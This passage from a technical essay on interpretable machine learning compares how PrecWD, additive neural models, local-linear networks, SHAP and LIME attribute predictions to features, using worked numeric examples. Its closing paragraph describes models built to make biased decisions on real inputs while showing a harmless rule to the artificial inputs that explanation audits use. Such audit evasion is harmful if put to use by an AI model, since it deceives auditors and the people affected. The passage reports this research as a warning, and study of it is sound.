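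Xie and Liu's wording supports both corrections. They describe the quantity as the expected prediction "conditioned on" $X_1 = c$ and say that the samples come from the distribution with $X_1 = c$. Their concern about sparse data also suggests a conditional average, because partial dependence doesn't need any video to have the value $c$. But they first define the effect with the other features fixed and then average it over those features, which suggests partial dependence. The generator they describe produces complete videos and has no input for specifying readability. The simplest program matching that description would generate videos and overwrite their readability with 60 and then 61, which computes partial dependence.

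A third calculation avoids the error in the example and stays close to the data. It takes only videos with a readability of about 60, raises their readability to 61 and averages the changes in the prediction. Accumulated local effects work this way within each interval. The table compares the calculations on the earlier correlated data.

| Calculation for the effect of a plain script | $f = b$ | $f = 2a - b + 3ab$ |
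|---|---|---|
| Change the script in all videos (partial dependence) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Compare videos with plain and technical scripts (conditional averages) | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Change the script only in videos with technical scripts | 0 | 2.6 |
| The printed integral, taken literally | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Other methods have the same problem. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in their paper on the model-explanation package *midr*, note that SHAP was originally defined with conditional averages. These are hard to estimate, so practical software often uses averages over all the data instead.

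In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a feature's own effect as its conditional average minus the overall average, but they consider such averages infeasible to estimate directly when there are many features. Their method instead divides each feature into bins and jointly fits the effects of all features and pairs of features to the network's predictions. For $f = b$, their definition gives the script a difference of 0.6, but the joint fit would assign the whole effect to the length and none to the script. So when features are correlated, the estimate can be more sensible than the definition it approximates.

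### Inputs that no video could have

If PrecWD's effect is a partial dependence, the generator's realism helps less than it seems to, because the program overwrites the feature's value in the generated data. For example, the generator may have learned that scripts with many medical terms are hard to read. The program then gives some of these scripts a very high readability score, a combination that may not occur in any real video. Xie and Liu compared real videos with artificial ones whose values had not been overwritten, so their check did not test the inputs that determine the effect.

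PrecWD's predictions for such inputs are largely arbitrary because no training video constrained them. Asashiba and colleagues repeated Apley's simulation with 50 small neural networks. As in the original, the networks came close to the true function where there was data, but their partial dependence curves did not match the true ones.

Asashiba and colleagues ran the simulation to test explanation methods against a criterion they had defined. They call a method "pragmatically stable" if it gives the same explanation for empirically equivalent models, which are models that make the same predictions for every combination of features that occurs in reality. Partial dependence fails this test when features are correlated. Equivalent models can still be different functions, so faithful explanations of them may differ, which is useful to someone debugging a model. But a creator submits only real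 videos, so a difference that no real video can reveal doesn't matter to them.

PrecWD is more prone to this problem than a model with a few separate measurements, because many of its 854 features come from the same text or footage. Adding a medical term to a transcript also adds a word, changes the word pairs, and may lower readability. The total effect of medical terms is calculated by changing only their count, so the model makes predictions for a transcript that no one could write.

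The footage raises a similar problem because PrecWD holds it fixed while a feature changes. The effect of duration therefore compares a 12-minute and a 13-minute video with identical frames. The features also include a standard measure of picture quality computed from the frames, and its total effect measures what would happen if the score rose while the picture stayed the same. If viewers respond to the sharper picture, PrecWD may have learned this through the footage network, and the reported effect would omit that part. Even a new script tends to change the footage, since the presenter speaks for longer and the slides change.

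The artificial videos also have only feature values and no footage. This matters because the floor at zero can prevent the footage's contribution from cancelling in the subtraction. Xie and Liu remark that the footage network's output is always positive, apparently to justify leaving it out of the average. But a positive contribution doesn't guarantee a positive total, so a feature's effect can still depend on the footage. Averaging over real videos would solve this too, because each has its own footage.

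### What one unit means

A one-unit increase means one more word for transcript length, one more point for a readability score, and a change from no to yes for a yes-or-no feature such as whether a channel is verified. If sentiment scores are shares between 0 and 1, a one-unit increase is possible only from a text with none of that sentiment to a text with nothing else. For a text that starts at 0.3, the calculation would need a share of 1.3, which is above the possible maximum. PrecWD's piecewise curves are flat beyond the largest training value, but its deep network would keep extrapolating.

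A ranking of features by their effect per unit depends partly on the choice of units. If duration were measured in hours instead of minutes, its effect per unit would be roughly 60 times as large where the curve is straight. To make the effects comparable, Xie and Liu normalize them for their charts and for the table of total effects and linear-part weights, but they don't explain how in the main text of the preprint.

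Normalization changes the order of the effects. In the text, one more unit of transcript readability adds 757.402 predicted daily views, and one more medical term in the transcript adds 440.649. In the normalized table, readability has 0.390 and medical knowledge has 0.940. These figures could both be right, for example, if the normalization multiplies each effect by how much the feature varies, and the count of medical terms varies about 4.1 times as much as readability. But the normalized values would then no longer be effects of one unit, and an earlier draft treats some of them as if they were, stating that verification of a channel adds 0.443 units of daily views.

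The 757 views are also hard to reconcile with PrecWD's reported error. Its mean squared error on the health videos is 165.4, or a typical error of about 13. If both numbers are in daily views, one point of readability changes the prediction by 59 times the typical error. An accurate model could in principle predict such large swings, but if daily views had a standard deviation of around 757, their variance would be about 573,000. Even the worst model in Xie and Liu's comparison, whose mean squared error of 999 is six times PrecWD's, would then explain 99.8% of the variance, which is hard to believe.

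The study of misinformation videos raises the same puzzle. Xie and colleagues report that one more medical term in a video's description adds 138.69 daily views, while the model's average absolute error is 5.6. They report that verification adds 0.8 daily views.

A likely explanation is that the errors are in scaled units and the larger effects are in views. Without knowing the scale, readers can't tell whether the effect of readability is important. If one scaled unit were 1,000 views, the typical error on the health videos would be about 13,000 views a day, and a gain of 757 would be small by comparison. If the unit were ten views, the typical error would be about 130, and the gain would be almost six times the error.

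### Would the procedure work on any black box?

Every step after training uses PrecWD only to turn inputs into predictions. The generator's losses contain no prediction error, and PrecWD doesn't need artificial videos to make a prediction. If a random forest replaced PrecWD, the program could generate the same videos, change the same feature and take the difference between the new model's predictions. Xie and Liu were also free to add the footage network because the computation doesn't depend on the model's parts.

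This matches the usual description of a post-hoc method. Asashiba and colleagues call a method model-agnostic if it relies only on a model's inputs and outputs, and give partial dependence, which dates from 2001, as an example. Kim and colleagues treat a trained network as a black box and compute tables of effects from its responses, so a network needs no special design to be explained this way.

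Xie and Liu classify PrecWD as model-based because it interprets the original prediction model directly, whereas SHAP and LIME fit a separate explanation model. The distinction has some merit. PrecWD's total effect is a difference between two predictions from the same model, so Rudin's objection that an explanation model's predictions could differ from the original's doesn't apply. But by this definition, partial dependence would make every black box interpretable by design. Xie and Liu also write that most model-based methods need a new interpretation when the architecture changes. When they tuned PrecWD, they replaced its deep network with several other kinds, and the effect formula would have stayed the same for all of them.

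PrecWD's architecture helps in computing the total effect. The footage network never receives the named features, so the footage adds a fixed amount to each video's total, and above the floor the effect of readability is the same whatever the footage shows. If the network mixed footage and features, the effect could differ with every scene, and a generator would have to produce realistic footage to go with each list of features, which is far harder than producing 854 numbers. PrecWD's outputs also change continuously, so a small step in a feature gives a meaningful difference, unlike in a decision tree.

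Both advantages are real but modest, and neither requires piecewise curves or attention-weighted pairs. An ordinary deep network for the features, with a separate network for the footage, would have them too. The case for PrecWD's design therefore depends on whether it predicts better than such a network, because a correct total effect is only as informative as the model it describes. The explanation seems to us post-hoc in the sense of Murdoch and colleagues, since it extracts information by running a finished model and doesn't require the model's structure to be readable.

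## Which other networks show their effects by design?

PrecWD's total effects are calculated from the network's predictions alone, so they could be calculated for any other network in the same way. A more readable design could let users work out a feature's effect from a few terms of the model and see which other features that effect depends on. Some networks are designed for this by limiting which features can enter the same term. Others keep the form of a linear regression but compute new coefficients for every input. Users can usually get exact unit effects from the first kind of network, but usually not from the second.

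### One curve per feature

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2021) use a separate neural network for each curve $f_j(x_j)$ of a generalized additive model and train all the networks together. By convention, each curve averages zero, because otherwise one curve could move up by 10 and another down by 10 without changing any prediction.

Ordinary networks tend to smooth over sudden jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues also offer a hidden unit that computes $\phi(e^{w}(x-b))$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Because the weight $w$ is an exponent, a moderate value such as 5 multiplies $x-b$ by about 148, so the curve can rise almost vertically.

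In their model of Californian house prices, the curve for median income rises in a nearly straight line where data are plentiful. The curve for longitude jumps near the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. The income curve directly shows how much one more unit of income changes the predicted price, whatever the house's other features.

This holds on the scale of the sum, which isn't always the scale of the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a probability, and one more unit of a feature adds 1 to the log-odds. The probability rises from 12% to 27% if the log-odds start at −2, but from 50% to 73% if they start at 0. The total effect on the probability therefore depends on the other features, even though the model has no interaction terms.

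Separate networks become expensive when there are many features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, build every curve from the same small set of shapes:

$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{jk}\, h_k(x_j)$$

A single network learns the shapes $h_k$, and each feature has its own mixing weights $a_{jk}$. For example, suppose the shapes are $h_1(x)=x$ and $h_2(x)=x^2$, with features scaled between 0 and 1. Weights of 3 and −2 give the length feature a curve that rises until 0.75 and then falls, while weights of 1 and 0 give the readability feature a straight line.

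With the network sizes that Radenovic and colleagues typically use, including 100 shapes, a model of PrecWD's 854 features would need about 149,000 parameters, compared with 5.5 million for separate networks. The unit effect is still as easy to read, because each curve depends on one feature.

### Terms for pairs

A GA2M is a generalized additive model with added terms for pairs of features. With three features, it has three curves and three pair terms:

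$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \bigl[f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3)\bigr] + \bigl[f_{12}(x_1, x_2) + f_{13}(x_1, x_3) + f_{23}(x_2, x_3)\bigr]$$

To find the effect of one more unit of feature $j$, a reader adds the change in its own curve to the change in every pair term that contains it:

$$f_j(x_j+1) - f_j(x_j) + \sum_{k \neq j}\bigl[f_{jk}(x_j+1, x_k) - f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)\bigr]$$

The result is exact on the scale of the sum, with the other features held fixed. It also doesn't depend on how the model splits an effect between curves and pair terms. In the earlier model $f = 2a - b + 3ab$, where $a$ is a plain script and $b$ a long video, a plain script raises $f$ by $2 + 3 = 5$ for a long video. After purification with independent features, the script's curve contributes 3.5 and the pair term 1.5, again 5 in total.

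Radenovic and colleagues extend their shared shapes to pairs by learning one set of two-feature surfaces and, for each pair, the weights that mix them. The model is still hard to read when it includes many pairs. With 854 features, each feature belongs to 853 pairs, so its effect could have 854 parts (one for the feature alone and one for each pair) unless the modeller keeps only a few pairs.

Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, use one shared network for all pairs:

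$$f(x) = g\Bigl(b + \sum_{j \le k} w_{jk}\, h_{jk}(x)\Bigr), \qquad h_{jk}(x) = \sigma\bigl(f_\theta(\phi_j(x_j), \phi_k(x_k), e_{jk})\bigr)$$

Here $g$ turns the sum into a prediction, $\phi_j$ converts a feature's value into a list of numbers, and $f_\theta$ is the shared network. The function $\sigma$ keeps each result between 0 and 1, so a pair's contribution has a size of at most $|w_{jk}|$. The terms with $j=k$ are curves for single features.

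The list $e_{jk}$ contains learned numbers that identify the pair, which lets the shared network treat length and readability differently from length and sentiment. PrecWD's attention formula has no such identifier, so it treats all pairs with equal products alike.

Richman and colleagues apply the model to French car insurance, where it predicts the number of claims per year from nine features. One driver's sum, on a logarithmic scale, is −3.239, compared with an average of −2.776. These correspond to about 0.039 and 0.062 claims a year. SHAP attributes most of the reduction to the driver's bonus-malus level (a record of past claims) and population density.

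Restricting interactions to pairs makes SHAP values quick to compute. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. In any one order, the interaction between two features is credited to the one added later. Reversing the order credits it to the other feature, so averaging any order with its reverse splits every interaction equally and gives the same result as averaging over all orders.

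For nine features, the method takes 20 evaluations of the average prediction with some features fixed. Richman and colleagues compare this with trying all 362,880 orders of the features. But a general network would need only 512 evaluations, one for each possible subset, because different orders share many of the same subsets. The method therefore saves less computation than their comparison suggests. The values are exact only for the chosen background sample, which contains 2,000 policies in their example.

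### Curves beside a transformer

NAMformer keeps one readable curve per feature but doesn't limit interactions. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, whose conference version followed in 2026, add the curves to a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from all the features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(\epsilon_j) + G(\Xi)$$

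The list of numbers $\epsilon_j$ represents feature $j$ before the transformer mixes it with the others, and $\Xi$ is the mixed result. A wide-and-deep model has the same arrangement, so the transformer could capture part or all of the effect that a feature's curve is meant to show.

To prevent this, training randomly leaves out some of the terms at each step. When only the curve $f_j$ is left, it has to predict the outcome alone, and its best prediction is the average outcome among cases with that value of the feature. Thielmann and colleagues call this average the marginal effect.

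This target is a conditional average, so when features are correlated, it also includes the effects of other features that tend to occur with the one being measured. In the running example with correlated data, the target for a plain script is 3.8, although rewriting the script changes the prediction by 2 or 5. The target for a long video is 2.6. The curves would therefore add 6.4 when a short video with a technical script is replaced by a long one with a plain script. The prediction rises by only 4, so the transformer has to subtract 2.4.

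It is also doubtful that training reaches this target. Thielmann and colleagues drop each term with probability 0.1 in their simulations. If the drops are independent, a model with nine features would use one particular curve alone about once in a billion steps. Their proof bounds a curve's error with an expression that divides by this probability. They reduce the bound to twice the model's overall error only by assuming how the error is spread across the dropout patterns.

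Training drops only the transformer much more often, at about 4% of steps. At those steps the curves must predict as an ordinary additive model, whose weight for a plain script in the running example is 3.5, not 3.8. The curves probably end up closer to that model, and in the simulations they often resembled the true curves. Either way, they summarize each feature's association with the outcome, and a reader who wants a unit effect would still have to run the transformer.

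### Guarantees with interactions of any order

An additive model can also have terms for three or more features:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{H}} f_T(x_T)$$

Each $T$ is a group of features that share a term, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the list of groups. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of explanation for these models, the smallest set of features that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the remaining features take within a permitted range.

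Suppose the running example counts a video as successful if $2a - b + 3ab$ is at least zero. A long video with a plain script scores 4 and a short one scores 2, so a plain script alone guarantees success. Length alone doesn't, because a long video with a technical script scores −1. The explanation is therefore "plain script", which identifies what guarantees the classification but gives no effect size.

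Without interactions, a computer can find such a set using a number of checks proportional to the model's size. In each check, a program tries to prove a property of a neural network. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once terms can contain several features, the general problem is as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if the number of features per term is capped. The number of checks then grows exponentially in the worst case.

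One of their two ways around this is a stricter test that lets a feature take different values in different terms, so the program can examine each term separately. The test is safe but sometimes requires more features than necessary. With the score $0.5a - b + 3ab$, a plain script guarantees success, since the score is 0.5 for a short video and 2.5 for a long one. The stricter test rejects the plain script as sufficient because it counts the video as long in $-b$ and short in $3ab$, which gives −0.5.

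The other way keeps the original test but requires features to interact only within separate groups. If length interacts with readability, and readability with sentiment, all three belong to one group. If the largest group is small, the method finds the smallest sufficient set without an exponential number of checks.

The difficulty is covering every permitted value of the remaining features. Computing a unit effect for one video takes only two predictions, and in an additive model only the terms containing the changed feature can differ between them.

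### Coefficients that change with the input

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, keep the appearance of a linear regression and let a neural network choose the coefficients:

$$g(\mu(x)) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j(x)\, x_j$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the predicted average outcome. The network computes each feature's coefficient from all the features, so the model can represent interactions of any order. Each product $\beta_j(x)\,x_j$ is a feature's contribution, and the contributions plus the intercept add up exactly to $g(\mu(x))$. If the coefficient for length is 30 in a 12-minute video, length contributes $30 \times 12 = 360$.

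It is tempting to conclude that a thirteenth minute would add 30. But changing the length also changes the coefficients, including those of other features. The slope of the sum with respect to feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j(x) + \sum_k x_k\, \frac{\partial \beta_k(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

and the coefficient is only its first part. Take one feature and the function $x^2$, which LocalGLMnet would write as $\beta(x)\,x$ with $\beta(x) = x$. At $x=3$ the coefficient is 3, but the slope is 6 and a full unit step changes the prediction by $16 - 9 = 7$.

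Richman and Wüthrich justify the local reading by saying that the coefficients are roughly constant close to a given input, but that isn't enough. When $x$ and its coefficient both rise from 3 to 3.1, the prediction rises by 0.61, about twice the 0.3 that a coefficient of 3 implies. The change in the coefficient is small, but the model multiplies it by the whole value of the feature.

Mesomorphic networks have almost the same form. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a network that produces a complete linear model for each case:

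$$f(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_m w_m(x)\, x_m$$

The intercept also changes with the input. For classification, the network produces one formula per class, then converts the results into probabilities. Kadra and colleagues explain a prediction by $w_m(x)\,x_m$, which is how much the generated formula's output would fall if feature $m$ were zero. This calculation keeps the other weights fixed, but the network would produce new ones for the changed input.

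Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, extend the approach to images with their PiNets:

$$\hat y_k = \hat a_k + \hat b_k \sum \hat\pi_k(x) \circ z$$

The network computes coefficients $\hat\pi_k(x)$ for class $k$ and multiplies them entry by entry with interpretable features $z$, which can be the image's own pixels. If the pixels showing a cat contribute 9 to the score for "cat" and those showing a litter box contribute 1, the explanation shows that the model relied mostly on the cat. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such an explanation aligned because the network builds its prediction directly from it.

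*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) combines local linear prediction with in-context learning, where a pretrained model receives labelled cases as part of its input instead of training on them. The resulting coefficients can depend on both the labelled cases and the case being predicted.

### Same predictions, different attributions

The predictions don't determine the coefficients. The running example can be written in at least two ways:

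$$2a - b + 3ab = a(2 + 3b) - b = 2a + b(3a - 1)$$

For a long video with a plain script, $a(2+3b) - b$ credits 5 to the script and −1 to the length, while $2a + b(3a-1)$ credits 2 to each. Both pairs of credits add up to the prediction of 4, and both forms give the right prediction for all other videos. A creator would conclude from the first form that the length hurts and from the second that it helps as much as the script. Dividing the interaction equally would credit 3.5 to the script and 0.5 to the length, and any other division is also possible.

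Accurate predictions therefore can't settle which explanation is right. For a creator who wants to know what a change would do, the unit effects can. At this video they are 5 for the script and 2 for the length:

| Form | Coefficient of $a$ at (1,1) | Coefficient of $b$ at (1,1) | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a(2+3b) - b$ | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| $2a + b(3a-1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $a(2+3b) + b(3a-1) - 3ab$ | 5 | 2 | −3 |

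Only the last form has both unit effects as coefficients, and it needs an intercept that depends on the input. LocalGLMnet's intercept is fixed, and in this example it must be 0 because the prediction is 0 when both features are 0. Contributions of 5 and 2 would then add up to 7, but the prediction is 4. So in a model with interactions, requiring contributions to add up to the prediction can make it impossible for every coefficient to be a unit effect.

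The frozen calculation used for mesomorphic networks fails in the same example. If the network has learned $a(2+3b) - b$, its formula for a long video with a plain script is $5a - b$. According to this formula, shortening the video would raise the prediction from 4 to 5, but the network actually predicts 2 for the short video.

In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) show that the problem exists even without interactions. Suppose the true function is $x_1 + 3x_2$. At the point $(2, 4)$ the prediction is 14, which a network could produce with the weights 7 and 0 instead of 1 and 3. It can do the same at every point where $x_1$ isn't zero by setting the first weight to $(x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$ and the second to 0. A zero coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature.

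### Constraints on the coefficients

LocalGLMnet's formula does not prevent such exchanges. Richman and Wüthrich treat the division into contributions as a model assumption, comparable to Shapley values. But the assumption is only that some division exists, and many divisions fit. In practice, early stopping and the network's tendency to learn smooth functions may favour reasonable divisions, but neither guarantees one.

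Mesomorphic networks use an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the generated weights to the training error. It favours formulas with few large weights, but those formulas may not be the right ones. Hammer and colleagues argue that the penalty encourages the weights to collapse onto one feature. In their example, it would favour weights of 0 and 3.5, whose sizes add up to 3.5, over the true weights, whose sizes add up to 4. It wouldn't favour 7 and 0, whose sizes add up to 7. All three pairs give 14 at $(2,4)$.

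If all the feature values lie between −1 and 1, as many standardized values do, the lowest-penalty way to produce a prediction is to put all of it into the intercept. No feature then appears to matter in the formula. Hammer and colleagues saw nearly this result in a synthetic experiment, where an accurate network gave both relevant features weights close to zero.

They considered penalizing the difference between each weight and the network's slope, but found this costly to compute and sensitive to small irregularities. Their alternative tests each generated formula on nearby points:

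$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(f(\tilde x_k) - w_0(x) - \sum_j w_j(x)\,\tilde x_{kj}\Bigr)^2$$

The points $\tilde x_k$ lie on straight lines between the case $x$ and neighbours with the same class or a similar outcome. At $(2.5, 4)$, for example, the network predicts 14.5. The formula $7x_1$ gives 17.5 there, so it incurs a penalty. The formula $x_1 + 3x_2$ incurs none because it also gives 14.5.

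The penalty addresses the actual problem by requiring the coefficients to describe what happens when the input changes. Training weighs it against other goals, so the match is approximate. It also tests only the directions in which neighbouring cases differ. If two features always rise together, those cases can't show which one changes the output.

NIMO uses a stricter construction. Xu and colleagues write the prediction as

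$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j x_j\,\beta_j\bigl(1 + g_j(x_{-j})\bigr), \qquad g_j(0) = 0$$

The features are standardized, so zero is each feature's mean and one unit is one standard deviation. The correction $g_j$ depends on every feature except $j$ and is zero when those features are all at their means. A single network computes all the corrections, taking as input the features with $j$ masked and a code identifying $j$. Subtracting the network's output when the features are all zero makes $g_j$ zero at the means.

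This determines the coefficients $\beta_j$ uniquely. When every feature except $j$ is at its mean, the model reduces to $\beta_0 + \beta_j x_j$, so two models with the same predictions must have the same $\beta_j$. With the other features at their means, $\beta_j$ is also the exact effect of increasing $x_j$ by one unit.

The corrections remain ambiguous. If $a$ and $b$ are standardized features, both $a(2+3b) - b$ and $2a + b(3a-1)$ satisfy NIMO's conditions, with the same coefficients of 2 and −1. They differ only in whether the correction for $a$ or the one for $b$ contains the interaction. Xu and colleagues say that a feature contributes only through its own linear term, but their formula for its slope has a second part:

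$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \beta_j\bigl(1 + g_j(x_{-j})\bigr) + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,\beta_i\,\frac{\partial g_i(x_{-i})}{\partial x_j}$$

The second part is the feature's influence on the corrections of other features. Xu and colleagues' own toy example shows how large it can be. Apart from noise and an irrelevant third feature, its outcome is

$$3x_1\bigl(1 + \tanh(10x_2)\bigr) - 3x_2\bigl(1 + \sin(-2x_1)\bigr)$$

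The coefficient of $x_1$ is 3, which is the slope when $x_2$ is at its mean. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the corrected coefficient is about 6, but the full slope is about 9.

The construction also restricts NIMO's prediction to a straight line in any one feature when all the others are at their means. For an otherwise average video, NIMO therefore can't predict views that rise with length and then fall, a pattern that even a simple additive model can learn.

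For PiNets, the constraint comes mainly from the part of the network that produces the coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte tried a simple version that ignored the image's layout. It classified images accurately, but its coefficients highlighted the right areas about as well as chance. The network recognized the object in its earlier layers, then spread the resulting score over the pixels in a meaningless pattern. Such an explanation is still aligned because its contributions add up to the prediction.

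Their other versions build the coefficients with layers that preserve spatial structure, which encourages coherent regions. They also average several networks and, where possible, supervise the coefficients directly. As a check, they multiply the image by its coefficients and run the network again on the result. If the prediction changes a lot, the highlighted pixels weren't sufficient for it. These measures make the highlighted regions more meaningful, but the coefficients are still not unique.

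### Shapley outputs and piecewise polynomials

SASANet (Shapley Additive Self-Attributing Neural Network) is trained to divide its prediction among the features in one particular way, by their Shapley values. It learns to predict from any subset of the features, so it doesn't need to replace missing features with values from other cases. These predictions determine the Shapley values it should output. Adding those values to the prediction with no features gives the final prediction. Suppose it predicts 1.7 with no features, 3 from a plain script alone, 1.5 from a long video alone and 4 from both. The correct Shapley values are then 1.9 for the script and 0.4 for the length, and $1.7 + 1.9 + 0.4 = 4$.

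This resolves the ambiguity because the predictions for all subsets of features determine the Shapley values. The equality is learned in training, so it may be only approximate, and even exact Shapley values are not unit effects.

The Polyhedron Attention Module makes its function readable piece by piece. It divides the possible inputs into regions with flat boundaries and uses a polynomial in each. Interactions come from multiplying the linear functions that define the boundaries, so different regions can have interactions of different orders.

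As a simplified example, suppose the region of videos longer than 10 minutes with a readability above 50 has the term

$$0.2\,(\text{length} - 10)(\text{readability} - 50)$$

For an extra minute, this term adds 2 to the prediction at a readability of 60 and 6 at a readability of 80. The polynomial gives the exact effect of any change that stays inside the region. Calculating the effect of a change that crosses a boundary requires the polynomials on both sides. Many regions or high-order terms would make the model hard to read.

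### What each design makes exact

In the table, "unit effect" means the change in the model's sum when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.

| Model | Form | What is exact | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | $\beta + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$ | unit effect, from one curve | no interactions |
| Neural basis model | as above, with $f_j = \sum_k a_{jk}h_k$ | unit effect, from one curve | no interactions; all curves mix the same shapes |
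| GA2M | curves plus $\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$ | unit effect, given the values of the paired features | no interactions among three or more features |
| Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Network | $g(b + \sum_{j \le k} w_{jk}h_{jk})$ | unit effect, as in GA2M; SHAP values for a chosen background sample | no interactions among three or more features; each term is bounded |
| NAMformer | curves plus a transformer | sum of the terms | interactions are unrestricted; random dropout steers the curves |
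| Any-order additive model | $b + \sum_T f_T(x_T)$ | unit effect, from the terms containing the feature; smallest sufficient set if features interact only within small, separate groups | only listed groups interact; with larger groups, the search uses a stricter test and may return more features than necessary |
| LocalGLMnet | $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j(x)x_j$ | sum of the contributions | fixed intercept; nothing fixes the division |
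| Mesomorphic network | $w_0(x) + \sum_m w_m(x)x_m$ | sum of the contributions | L1 penalty; the 2026 version also tests weights on nearby points |
| NIMO | $\beta_0 + \sum_j x_j\beta_j(1+g_j(x_{-j}))$ | unit effect $\beta_j$ when all other features are at their means | a straight line in each feature at that point |
| PiNet | $\hat a_k + \hat b_k\sum \hat\pi_k(x)\circ z$ | sum of the contributions | network layout and training favour coherent regions |
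| SASANet | prediction with no features plus learned attributions | sum of the terms; Shapley values only as far as training succeeds | attributions must match the network's predictions from subsets |
| Polyhedron Attention Module | one polynomial per region | unit effect within a region, from its polynomial | flat boundaries; interactions are products of boundary functions |

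## How do SHAP and LIME compare?

SHAP and LIME need only a model's predictions, so they can explain any of these networks or an ordinary deep one. Xie and Liu object that both methods explain those predictions with a second model, whose effects can differ from the original's. This is a fair description of LIME but a poor one of exact SHAP values, which differ from the effects of unit changes mainly because they measure a different quantity.

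### Does a second model distort the effects?

LIME fits a linear model, often called a surrogate, to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one input. The earlier model $f = 2a - b + 3ab$ predicts 4 for a long video with a plain script. It predicts 2 if the video becomes short, −1 if the script becomes technical, and 0 if both change. No linear model fits all four values, because the effect of the script depends on the length. The surrogate can only approximate them, and its coefficients depend on how strongly LIME favours copies close to the original. Suppose each altered feature multiplies a copy's weight by a factor $w$, and LIME uses all four versions of the video:

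| | Script coefficient | Length coefficient | Prediction for the original video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, $w = 1$ | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Surrogate, $w = 0.5$ | 4 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Surrogate, $w = 0.1$ | 4.73 | 1.73 | 3.98 |
| Original model, exact unit changes | 5 | 2 | 4 |

With equal weights, the surrogate understates both effects by 1.5 and doesn't reproduce the prediction it is meant to explain. As the weights concentrate on the closest copies, its coefficients approach the exact unit changes. For a feature with many values, such as length in minutes, a very narrow neighbourhood gives the slope instead, which can differ from the effect of a whole minute. Running the original model twice gives the unit change for either kind of feature without a surrogate.

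Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as heuristic and derive the weights that make the same kind of regression produce Shapley values:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number left unaltered in a copy. The weight is infinite for the original input and for the copy with every feature altered, so the surrogate must match the model at both. In the example, the script gets 3.5 and the length 0.5, which add up to the full difference between 4 and 0. (The reference here is a single short video with a technical script. Relative to the average prediction, the script's SHAP value was 1.9.)

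The regression is only one way to do the calculation. The Shapley formula gives the same result directly from the model's outputs, without fitting anything:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(2-0) + (4-(-1))\bigr] = 3.5$$

Exact SHAP values therefore can't misstate the model through a poor fit. As the earlier examples showed, they don't measure how much the prediction changes when a feature increases by one unit. Lundberg and Lee call any explanation of a prediction an "explanation model", which may have encouraged the objection.

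The objection applies more strongly to conditional SHAP, which requires estimating how the unknown features vary with the known ones. PrecWD's average effects have a similar weakness because they depend on a second network that generates artificial videos.

### Sampling error

Exact SHAP values require an average prediction for every subset of features. Software usually samples the subsets, the background cases or both, so two runs can give different values for the same prediction. LIME's random copies cause the same problem, and a narrow neighbourhood makes it worse because fewer copies carry much weight.

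In the running example, the script's SHAP value of 1.9 has a typical sampling error of about 0.19 with 100 background videos and 0.019 with 10,000. The script's average effect, calculated as in PrecWD, has typical errors of 0.15 and 0.015 at the same sample sizes. Sampling error is so similar for the two measures that it is not a good reason to prefer either.

Effects are harder to estimate in models with complicated interactions. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) used a function that resembles a checkerboard in several dimensions, so that no feature has an effect without the others. With too few samples, the estimates showed false effects for single features and small groups of features. For a three-way checkerboard, these disappeared as the sample grew towards a million. For a seven-way checkerboard, the method could detect the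 interaction but would have needed a prohibitive number of samples to measure it precisely.

Analysts often rank features by averaging the absolute or squared SHAP values over many cases. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for such averages. They target the true relationship between features and outcome, so errors in the fitted model matter as well as sampling error. Suppose a feature's true SHAP values are all zero, but a fitted model gives it 0.1 in half the cases and −0.1 in the other half. The average absolute value is 0.1, and drawing more background cases won't reduce it.

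Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms for the fitted model's errors. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which invalidates the usual statistical theory, so they replace it with a smooth curve that comes closer to it as the data grow. The method also assumes that recombining features from different cases produces inputs that could really occur, which would be false if plain scripts appeared only in long videos. Even when the assumption holds, the intervals help a researcher learn about the data but don't tell a creator about one trained model.

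### Models built to mislead

Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that make biased decisions about real people but follow a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. An auditor who relies on LIME or SHAP mostly sees the harmless rule.

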